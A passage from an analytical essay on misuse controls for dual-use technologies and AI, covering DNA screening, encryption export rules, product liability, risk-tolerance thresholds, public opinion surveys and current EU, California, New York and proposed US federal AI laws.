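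Britain issued guidance on screening synthetic nucleic acid orders in 2024, and the proposed EU Biotech Act would make screening a legal duty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US market-access rules could lead foreign suppliers to screen orders without a treaty, because they want American customers.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the November policy but found gaps in it. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. Many older ones are already in laboratories, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects university biosafety officers to face a heavy workload. NTI adds that NIST's new duties depend on whether funding is available.

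Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation, has set targets for 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get. AI companies could usefully do the same by setting a target for access alongside one for security.

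### Encryption and intrusion software

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks and online shops depend on it, but criminals and foreign armies also use it to hide their messages. Until late 1996, the US government classed most encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export strong versions.

The control was based on the length of the key. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about a trillion, few enough for computers to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many values as a 40-bit one. Officials readily approved exports with 40-bit keys, so the browser maker Netscape offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found the key to one 40-bit Netscape message in eight days, using computers at universities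 and research institutes.

US export rules on encryption left honest users abroad with poor protection, and US companies lost sales to foreign competitors. I doubt the rules kept strong encryption from many adversaries who wanted it. PGP, a free encryption program, had been spreading around the world since 1991, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The rules probably slowed the spread of strong encryption in everyday software, which would have helped US intelligence, but outsiders cannot measure by how much. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export mass-market encryption with keys of any length, usually after a single technical review. Some of the harm outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption, which left their visitors open to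 eavesdropping.

A similar dispute began in 2013 over software for breaking into computers and phones. Researchers had found European surveillance products on the devices of dissidents and journalists. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty countries coordinate export controls, responded by adding the systems and technology used to create and operate "intrusion software" to its control list.

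Security researchers objected that the wording also caught their own work. A researcher in Berlin who finds a flaw in an American program may need to send the company a working demonstration, which can closely resemble an attacker's tool. When BIS proposed a US version of the controls in 2015, Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of export licences. BIS dropped the draft. In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The US rule that took effect in 2022 lets companies export to most customers without a licence and is strictest about governments that the US government distrusts.

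Export controls on surveillance software have had mixed results. Italy withdrew the surveillance company Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. But NSO Group, an Israeli company, went on selling phone spyware to governments that used it against journalists, and in 2021 the United States put the company on a trade blacklist. Export controls have since expanded to AI and covered two models in 2026.

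### Research that could be misused

In 2011 two scientific teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic, and which genetic changes health officials should watch for. Critics feared that publishing the details would help someone cause a pandemic.

The US policy on dual-use research of concern followed in 2012. It covered only seven kinds of experiment on fifteen pathogens and toxins. Funders and institutions had to identify such projects, weigh their risks and benefits, and agree on precautions. In 2014 the government went further and paused funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause also covered attempts to develop mice that could be infected with MERS. Scientists needed these mice to test treatments, and officials soon exempted some of that work.

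Nobody can say with much confidence whether this oversight has prevented an attack. Attacks with engineered pathogens are so rare that their absence is weak evidence that the oversight works. The burden on research is easier to see, because scientists can point to delayed projects and extra paperwork.

US rules on funding high-risk biology research changed again in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, or certain research abroad. Purely computational research remains eligible, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves an "entity of concern". The policy applies once researchers plan to physically make or modify the agent. An interagency group will monitor how AI changes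 biology.

That large exemption makes sense only if the step from design to laboratory remains difficult. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a report from the research institute RAND that proposes applying controls earlier, to biological data and software tools. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, proposes tiers of access, so that only legitimate scientists could use the datasets most open to misuse. Much of that data is public because biologists published it to speed up discovery, and restricting it could slow medical progress. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) proposes that institutions review AI projects in biology much as they review experiments, by identifying the danger, weighing it against the benefit and repeating the review as the work changes. Hattab acknowledges that experts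 still dispute how far AI lowers the barriers to misuse.

### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

Manufacturers also have duties apart from these government controls. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide to writing safety standards, they should consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. People stand on chairs, for instance, so a chair maker has to consider what happens when they do. The EU's AI Act uses a similar definition that also covers interactions with other systems.

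These standards mostly address misuse by careless or hurried people. Under the international standard for medical devices, foreseeable misuse can be intentional, but intentional misuse includes a nurse skipping a step to save time, which is very different from poisoning someone. Ziosi and colleagues argue that AI developers have to consider uses beyond those they intend. They also find that developers are uneven in how they record intended uses and limits in the documents they publish with a model.

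In US law, a design is generally defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Courts usually decide this by weighing the alternative's costs against its benefits, whereas British safety law requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Manufacturers are not automatically excused when a product is used in a way they did not intend. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that carmakers must design for crashes because crashes are foreseeable, even though they are not an intended use of a car.

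A maker has a better defence when someone else deliberately used the product to commit a crime, because courts often treat the crime as breaking the causal link between the product and the harm. This defence doesn't apply if the maker had a duty to guard against that crime.

Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued a maker of ammonium nitrate, and the owner of the World Trade Center sued fertiliser makers over the 1993 bombing there. The plaintiffs argued that the companies could have sold a less explosive fertiliser. Appeals courts rejected both claims in 1998 and 1999, holding that the makers could not reasonably have foreseen the bombings. The court in the World Trade Center case also stressed that the bombers had altered the product and mixed it with other ingredients.

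In 2003, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a claim that Boeing should have designed stronger cockpit doors before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Hijacking was a known danger, and the doors were meant partly to keep intruders out. The judge did not decide whether Boeing was liable.

Responsibility passes to the user more easily when the crime is unusual, when the criminal has to transform the product, and when a safer design would spoil it for everyone else. An AI company that has tested its model for help with cyberattacks and published the results can hardly argue that a cyberattack was too unusual to foresee. The developer of an open-weight model could argue that a criminal transformed the product by removing its safeguards, but that argument is weaker if the developer knew how easily people could remove them.

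Legislatures can also decide whether makers are liable when their products are misused. In 2005 the US Congress shielded gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. The exceptions include cases where the maker knowingly broke the laws on gun sales.

### What makes a control tolerable

The more successful controls restrict the hazardous part of a product and leave the rest alone. This is possible when honest users don't need the hazardous part. Hydrogen peroxide limited to a 12% concentration still bleaches hair, but encryption limited to 40-bit keys is too weak to protect a bank. Some uses of AI can be controlled this way. For example, a programmer can debug software with a model that refuses to write ransomware. Penetration testing is harder to control this way because the tester needs the same ability as the attacker.

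Regulators usually check the buyer when a weaker product won't work. Farmers can buy strong fertiliser, and a virologist with a good reason can order a sequence of concern. Identity checks for AI users follow the same logic.

Regulators also revise controls that catch too many honest users, as they did with encryption, intrusion software and the 2024 draft on DNA. These revisions can be slow. Security researchers waited four years for the Wassenaar exemptions, whereas an AI company can adjust a classifier within days. Regulators tighten controls too. The EU tightened its precursor rules, and US guidance lowered the length of DNA to screen for from 200 units to 50. DNA screening has become stricter in one way and narrower in another, because it now looks at shorter sequences but for more specific dangers.

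### Where AI differs

Copying software costs almost nothing, so one copy of an open-weight model can supply everyone, whereas a bag of fertiliser can make only one bomb. Encryption is the closest precedent, and it suggests that controls become much less effective once a good version is freely available anywhere. Older benchtop DNA machines raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because new rules do not cover equipment that people already own. The provider of a hosted model is more like a DNA supplier, which sees each order before filling it. The AI provider may see even more, since it can follow a whole conversation and notice when individually harmless questions become worrying in combination.

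An AI model also covers many hazards at once. The EU's precursor rules deal with a short list of chemicals, and NIST can maintain a list of dangerous sequences, but nobody can list every harmful question about chemistry, hacking and fraud, let alone every way of phrasing it. Checking the buyer is also harder. Owning a farm is a good reason to want fertiliser, but it isn't evidence that somebody should have help with viruses or with breaking into networks. An AI company has to either get different evidence for each field or trust a verified user with more than they need.

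Finally, a few companies supply the most capable AI models, while thousands of shops sell bleach. This concentration makes control easier, because a government that reaches agreement with three or four firms has covered most of the leading models. It also means that one firm's mistakes affect more people. A filter that is too strict can quickly hinder much of a profession, and users around the world can exploit a gap in one that is too loose. The advantage of concentration shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

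Preventing a crime that requires a physical product doesn't depend entirely on AI safeguards. Somebody with a chatbot's instructions for a bomb or a pathogen would still need the chemicals or the DNA. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening of DNA orders. AI companies have an obvious interest in a second barrier that somebody else operates, but that doesn't make it a bad idea. Fraud and hacking have no comparable checkpoint, because the criminal needs little beyond a computer and an internet connection. Preventing them therefore depends more on AI safeguards and on how quickly the intended victims can repair their defences.

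## How does risk tolerance change the standard?

People who agree on every fact about an AI tool can still disagree about whether to allow it, because they will accept different levels of risk for the same benefit.

Suppose a medical AI tool saves 1,000 lives a year. It also carries a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that somebody will misuse it to cause a disaster that kills 10 million people. Everyone involved accepts these figures. The expected number of deaths from misuse is then

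1/100,000 × 10,000,000 = 100 a year

Somebody who wants to save as many lives as possible on average would allow the tool, because it saves ten times as many people as it is expected to kill.

The British limit for industrial accidents, which is 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people, leads to the opposite answer. If the limit falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, the highest acceptable probability for 10 million deaths is

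1/5,000 × 50/10,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

The tool's risk is 10,000 times higher than that. The extension is only illustrative.

Other rules give an even wider range of answers. If anyone among the world's 8 billion people could be a victim, the average person's risk of dying is about 1 in 80 million a year, which British nuclear inspectors would regard as broadly acceptable. The Dutch nuclear limit, which Koessler and colleagues describe, is much stricter about large accidents. It requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely.

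| Rule | Limit | The invented tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives on average | fewer than 1,000 expected deaths a year | 100 | passes |
| British nuclear level for one person's risk | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 80 million | passes |
| British 50-death limit, extended | 1 in 1 billion a year | 1 in 100,000 | fails by a factor of 10,000 |
| Dutch nuclear limit, extended | 1 in 100 quadrillion a year | 1 in 100,000 | fails by a factor of a trillion |

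The tool fails the extended British limit because officials wrote that limit for a single site, and the limit doesn't take lives saved into account. Ten thousand refineries, each exactly at the limit, would together cause the same 100 expected deaths a year. Somebody therefore has to decide whether a tool used worldwide should count as one site or ten thousand.

Regulators also differ widely in how much risk they accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The looser limit is British and applies to transporting dangerous substances, while the stricter one is Swiss and applies to fixed installations and tunnels. This difference in coverage may explain some of the 100,000-fold gap, but probably not all of it.

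The rules also differ in how much they depend on a good estimate. If the true chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, the hypothetical tool would kill as many people on average as it saves. Underestimating the chance by a factor of ten is therefore enough to remove the case for allowing it. Under the extended British limit, the estimate would have to be 10,000 times too high for the tool to be allowed. Someone who distrusts the estimate has a reason to prefer the stricter limit, even if they think every death counts equally.

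Waiting to see what happens would not settle the argument, because the tool would probably run for a century without a disaster even if everyone had badly underestimated the risk. The chance of that is 99.9% if their estimate is right, and about 90% if the risk is a hundred times higher.

Risk tolerance also affects how strict a safeguard should be once a tool is allowed. Suppose a tighter filter would halve the chance of disaster but block so many doctors that the tool saved only 900 lives a year. The filter would prevent 50 expected deaths from misuse but lead to 100 more deaths from disease, so someone counting lives would leave it out. The British ALARP rule, with a disproportion factor of 3, would require the company to install it. But that treats a death from misuse as three times as bad as a death from disease, and few people would defend that weighting without giving a reason.

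### How people judge risk

One possible reason is that the victims of misuse never agreed to the risk. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that societies learn by trial and error to balance a technology's benefits and harms acceptably. If so, accident statistics should show how much risk people accept. Starr compared death rates with benefits for activities such as flying, driving and hunting. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them.

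The factor of 1,000 is rough, and researchers who later reworked Starr's data found that it depended heavily on his assumptions. His method also fails to distinguish between accepting a risk and not knowing about it. People put up with asbestos for decades because they did not know it was harming them.

In the late 1970s, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked groups in Oregon, including students and members of the League of Women Voters, to rate the risks of 30 activities and technologies. They also asked a group of risk experts. Both the students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous, although they expected it to kill fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. The experts, whose rankings followed the number of deaths much more closely, ranked it 20th.

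The public saw nuclear power as imposed, unfamiliar, hard to control and potentially catastrophic, and they dreaded it. Their judgment was not simply a mistake about the death toll. In later studies, two broad qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, explained much of the difference in how people judged hazards.

If this account is right, people will judge different misuses of the same AI tool very differently. Fraud is familiar, while an engineered epidemic is unfamiliar and dreadful, and its victims have no choice about being exposed. Most people would probably want a stricter standard for help with biology than for help with fraud, even if the expected harm were the same.

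### Should these attitudes bind policy?

Regulators have good reason not to follow public attitudes too closely. *Risk within Reason* argues that people overreact to improbable but vivid risks such as terrorism, to harms caused by acting rather than by failing to act, and to new technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, while doing too little to reduce the risks of driving and diet. It adds that overspending is likely when the people exposed to a risk do not share the cost of reducing it. Misuse of AI has all the features that lead people to overreact, so a regulator who followed public feeling might spend a great deal to prevent very few deaths.

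*Science, Values, & Risk* defends the opposite view, that risk is inherently subjective and nobody can measure it without making value judgements. Even counting deaths involves a choice. A disease that kills 100 children and one that kills 100 people in their nineties are equal by number of deaths, but not by years of life lost.

It also matters who makes these judgements. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that Starr thought experts in a democracy should measure the risk and leave others to decide whether it is acceptable. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of making that decision themselves and using talk of an arms race with China to justify lower standards. Their main concern is military AI, but companies that sell tools to the public also decide how much risk other people will bear. The companies can fairly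 reply that no legislature has set a numerical limit for them. Releasing a model still means accepting some level of risk, even if nobody has written that level down.

Some of these attitudes deserve more weight in policy than others. Objecting to imposed risks is a view about fairness, which statistics cannot prove wrong. Overestimating how many people a technology kills is a factual mistake, and the remedy is better information rather than a stricter rule. Unfamiliarity is between the two, since it is a sensible reason for a safety margin while there is little evidence, but the margin should shrink as evidence accumulates.

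### Limits on risk and limits on ability

Koessler and colleagues wrote the first full treatment of risk limits for AI in June 2024. A month earlier, 16 AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to say which risks they would consider intolerable.

The paper distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, for example "no more than a 1 in a billion chance a year of 10 million deaths". A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, for example "can break into a well-defended company network without help".

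Ability is easier to test than risk, but risk also depends on how many people want to do harm, how skilled they are and how well society is prepared. The same hacking ability is less dangerous after hospitals have patched their software, but a capability threshold does not reflect that. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can set overly strict thresholds if they consider only whether an ability could cause great harm and not how likely that harm is.

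They recommend that a company set its capability thresholds by mapping the ways a model could lead to harm, which would help it estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level would become the threshold, and the company would decide in advance which safeguards it triggers.

Starting from risk lets a company compare very different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths. Otherwise, it might unknowingly guard much more heavily against cyberattacks than against an equally harmful biological threat. Setting the risk limit before testing the model also makes it harder for managers to decide that whatever risk they find is acceptable.

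A limit also needs a clear scope. US regulators of space launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same overall. An AI company that allowed a 1 in a billion risk from each of ten kinds of misuse would be ten times as tolerant as one that applied the same limit to the total. The period covered also matters. A company that counted only harm within 12 months of release would miss an attack that took several years to prepare.

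Koessler and colleagues identify three value judgements that nobody can avoid when setting the level.

1. *How much do benefits count against harms?* Shipping regulators borrowed a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefit. That would work badly for AI, because revenue leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery.
2. *How much should the cost of safeguards count?* A regulator can loosen the limit when safeguards are expensive. It can also keep a fixed upper limit and let cost matter only below it, as British regulators do.
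3. *How cautious should the limit be when the estimates are uncertain?* A strict limit will sometimes block a tool that was safe enough, and a loose one will sometimes allow a tool that was not. The paper recommends a larger safety margin for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse.

Koessler and colleagues distinguish setting a risk limit from applying it. Whoever sets the upper limit should take benefits into account. Once the limit exists, it makes sense to say, as regulators often do, that no benefit can excuse a risk above it. The extended British limit would be a poor rule for the invented medical tool partly because nobody considered medical benefits when choosing the original number.

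### Informing a decision without determining it

Because risk estimates are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues advise companies to let risk thresholds inform their decisions without determining them. For example, a company that exceeded its threshold might have to run more thorough tests, or notify its board or a regulator with the power to stop the release.

A company could also keep a capability threshold that seemed too loose according to its risk estimates, if the benefits were substantial or it had good reason to distrust the estimates. This is the weakest part of the advice, because a company that wants to release a model can usually find a reason to distrust an inconvenient estimate. Requiring someone outside the company to agree would be safer.

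Koessler and colleagues suggest countering the incentive to produce low estimates by bringing in outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different steps towards an attack, so that no single assessor controls the result. Splitting up the estimate makes deliberate manipulation harder, but the result can still be far too low if the assessors are all optimistic. For example, if five assessors each give half the true probability for their step, the combined estimate is 32 times too low.

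Companies had made little visible progress towards risk thresholds by April 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues found that they still mostly relied on capability thresholds. These thresholds were often only loosely connected to specific harms, which makes the safeguards attached to them difficult to justify. Many companies also left out the safety margins that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for. They tended to judge each risk separately, with no stated method for deciding whether the total risk was acceptable.

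Companies also do not seem to have consulted the public about acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored company safety policies against a checklist and gave one company 0% for how it set its risk tolerance. The assessors found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable. It also had not explained any departures from the norms of other industries.

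Levy and Perl find no numerical level of acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act, the main US risk framework or the Council of Europe's AI treaty. They propose letting a public authority choose the number, which is close to the division of labour that Starr wanted.

Some campaigners would rather ban certain things outright than rely on numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces these "red lines" to arms control, humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. A red line is easier to understand than a probability, and a company cannot get around it by promising large benefits. But somebody still has to decide which abilities cross it, and a badly placed line could rule out a tool like the invented one without anyone counting the lives it would have saved.

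### What surveys reveal about tolerance

If companies and governments did ask the public, they might get an answer like the one Australians gave. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reported a University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI systems to "meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation". Noetel put the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year, and said expert assessments of the risk from AI were at least 4,000 times higher.

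The figures in Noetel's article allow a rough reconstruction of that calculation, which the article does not set out. Multiplying 150 by 4,000 gives 600,000 expected deaths a year, which fits the article's comparison with five Dreamliner crashes a day. Over the 75 years to 2100, that comes to 45 million expected deaths. The forecasters Noetel cites put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. At 2%, the catastrophe would have to kill more than 2 billion people on average to produce 45 million expected deaths.

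The "4,000 times" gap is therefore between a count of actual deaths and a forecast of an unprecedented disaster. The forecast covers threats that AI itself might create as well as misuse. It is of very little help in judging whether a particular tool for doctors or programmers is safe enough.

"Aviation-level safety" is also ambiguous. The hypothetical medical tool causes 100 expected deaths a year, fewer than commercial aviation, so it would meet the standard as Noetel measures it. It would fall far short of the limit aircraft designers use, one in a billion per flight-hour, even if that limit were applied per year instead.

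The 94% figure is weak evidence of how much risk people would accept, because the survey asked whether AI should be as safe as flying without mentioning what that would mean for medicine or prices. Most people have no reason to say no to that question. *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, which describes the 2024 round of the same survey, acknowledges that answers might change if the trade-offs were more prominent.

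The newer survey did ask about some trade-offs. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, far fewer than the 94% who expected aviation-level safety. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% of them expected aviation-level safety but did not refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for those benefits.

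The survey also found that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the delay would prevent 450,000 expected deaths, while going without the invented tool for ten years would lead to 10,000 deaths. Someone who only wanted to save the most lives would also choose the delay, so supporting it does not require unusual caution. Risk tolerance matters much more when the chance of disaster is very small.

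Other polls show that people's answers depend on the options they are given. Calabrese (2026), in *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*, describes a poll for a safety campaign. The most popular choice was a balance between innovation and regulation, but when the pollsters removed that option, 69% chose strict rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely US voters and paired most policies with the strongest objection to them. Mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8% and beat a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. But when the choice was between a ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban.

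These polls are good evidence that most people want binding rules and do not trust companies to regulate themselves. People have also become more cautious. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports that 65% of Australians in a Lowy Institute survey thought so in November 2026, compared with 52% in 2024. But a regulator could not set a numerical limit from these answers. Pollsters would help more by describing a specific tool, stating how many people it is likely to help and harm, and asking respondents at what point they would refuse it.

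### The cost of caution

The case for a high risk tolerance starts with the harm that refusing a tool can cause. Banning the hypothetical medical tool would prevent 100 expected deaths a year but cause 1,000. Most of the 1,000 would be patients whose illness a doctor caught too late, and neither their families nor the regulator would know that the tool would have saved them.

Germany's retreat from nuclear power, for example, reduced a risk that people dreaded but increased a familiar one, air pollution, that killed more of them. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that replacing the closed reactors, mostly with coal power, caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

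Refusing to provide a security tool also leaves flaws open to criminals, who may find them with an AI model from elsewhere. According to the AI Policy Institute's summary, opponents of regulation argue more broadly that early rules would sacrifice progress in drug discovery and cheaper access to medical and legal expertise, and would give China an advantage.

Delaying a tool's release does less harm than refusing to release it, but it still does some. Holding back the hypothetical tool for two years to build better safeguards would mean 2,000 deaths the tool could have prevented and avoid 200 expected deaths, a net loss of 1,800 lives. If the new safeguards then cut the chance of disaster by nine-tenths, they would save 90 expected lives a year and take 20 years to make up for that loss. Few AI models stay in use that long, although later models could use the same safeguards.

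These arguments are strong, but they depend on benefits that are often as uncertain as the risks. A company has as much reason to overstate how many lives its tool will save as to understate the chance of misuse, so a regulator should ask for evidence on both. Another tool or a second doctor might have saved some of the 1,000 patients anyway. The people who gain are also not always the people at risk. A patient in a rich country may benefit from a tool whose misuse starts an epidemic in a country where hardly anyone can afford it.

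A high risk tolerance is easiest to defend for harms such as fraud, which are mostly small, frequent and repairable, so a company that has been too relaxed will notice the growing losses in time to correct its mistake.

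## What limits do laws and company policies set today?

Laws and company policies on AI misuse mostly state how severe a harm would have to be, or what a model would have to be able to do, before someone must act. The main laws and the main safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set no numerical limit on how likely the harm may be.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could damage public health, safety or society on a large scale. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The amount of computation is easy to measure before anyone tests the model, but it is only a rough indicator of ability. The developer can therefore argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the group, and the European Commission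 can add one that is below it.

The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act calls for measures proportionate to the risks, taking into account their severity and probability. It leaves the details, including how to decide which risks are acceptable, to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign, such as Meta, have to show compliance in some other way.

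A company that has signed the Code decides whether a model is safe enough in five steps:

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Every company has to consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
2. For each risk, it normally defines measurable tiers of model ability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
3. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound.
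4. It compares the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for mistaken tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected.
5. It goes ahead only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model.

The Code requires companies to define and justify a limit, but lets them choose where to set it. They may include risk estimates in their tiers but don't have to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the Code closely, with a section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable and tiers for the same four risks. The Commission can now ask a company why it chose a particular tier, which is better than having no stated limit, but two companies could still give reasonable justifications for accepting very different levels of risk.

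The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, although developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require more safeguards. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not need a court's permission to act, but the developer can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. These powers are much weaker against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

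### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
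- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The second of these leaves a large gap for misuse. A criminal who directs each step of an AI tool's attack on a hospital network is providing human oversight, so the attack probably falls outside the definition no matter how much damage it does. The law also excludes help that only provides information already public in a similar form.

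California's definition gives no frequency, unlike the British limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 people. A company could read "material" as 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and no court has yet ruled on which is right.

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities. According to the summary Anthropic gave when it endorsed the bill, they must also publish a risk assessment before releasing a powerful new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

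New York's legislature originally passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's, including the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and can fine them up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

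Neither state requires a company to get approval before releasing a model. Both mainly require companies to keep the promises they publish, which makes it safer to promise little. A developer can break a commitment to block 99% of dangerous requests much more easily than a commitment to "appropriate" safeguards.

### Federal guidance and competing bills

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, is the most detailed official American advice on misuse. It advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, measure it, and make sure they have dealt with it before release. The second draft, from January 2025, added material on biology and cyber and put more emphasis on how much a model adds to existing risk. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version, and the advice is voluntary. In June 2026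 a House committee approved a bill that would put NIST's AI centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but the bill would not make its guidance binding.

Congress is considering a national AI law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a broad AI bill that would override some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the two lawmakers moved its rules for the most advanced models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the size of the developer, including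 risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would replace differing state rules with a national standard.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

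Anthropic has been promoting a competing draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. Under it, the government could block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to prove this risk to a federal court. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public.

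Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to win in court before it could impose any restriction. In Europe, the Commission can restrict a model first, and the developer can then sue.

The word "imminent" is a serious weakness in a law about misuse. If a model created a 1 in 100 chance each year of an engineered epidemic that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. But the government might be unable to show that an attack was imminent until somebody was already preparing one, which would be far too late for an open-weight model.

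Critics also object that Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. The FRONTIER Act would require them to meet standards and hold a licence. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects evaluators under the draft to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving a model on the market. I find this objection less persuasive than the others, because by that stage the judge would already have found an imminent risk of catastrophe.

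*Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026) quotes the company describing the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". There is a reasonable case for a high bar for bans, because a ban takes a tool away from every legitimate user and officials could use the power to punish a company they dislike. Even Hashim praises the draft's rules on company security. But the draft is weaker than what Anthropic proposed in June. At that time, Anthropic mentioned licensing evaluators and said that Congress should override state laws only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the company's own strongest proposals. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said after the criticism that it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

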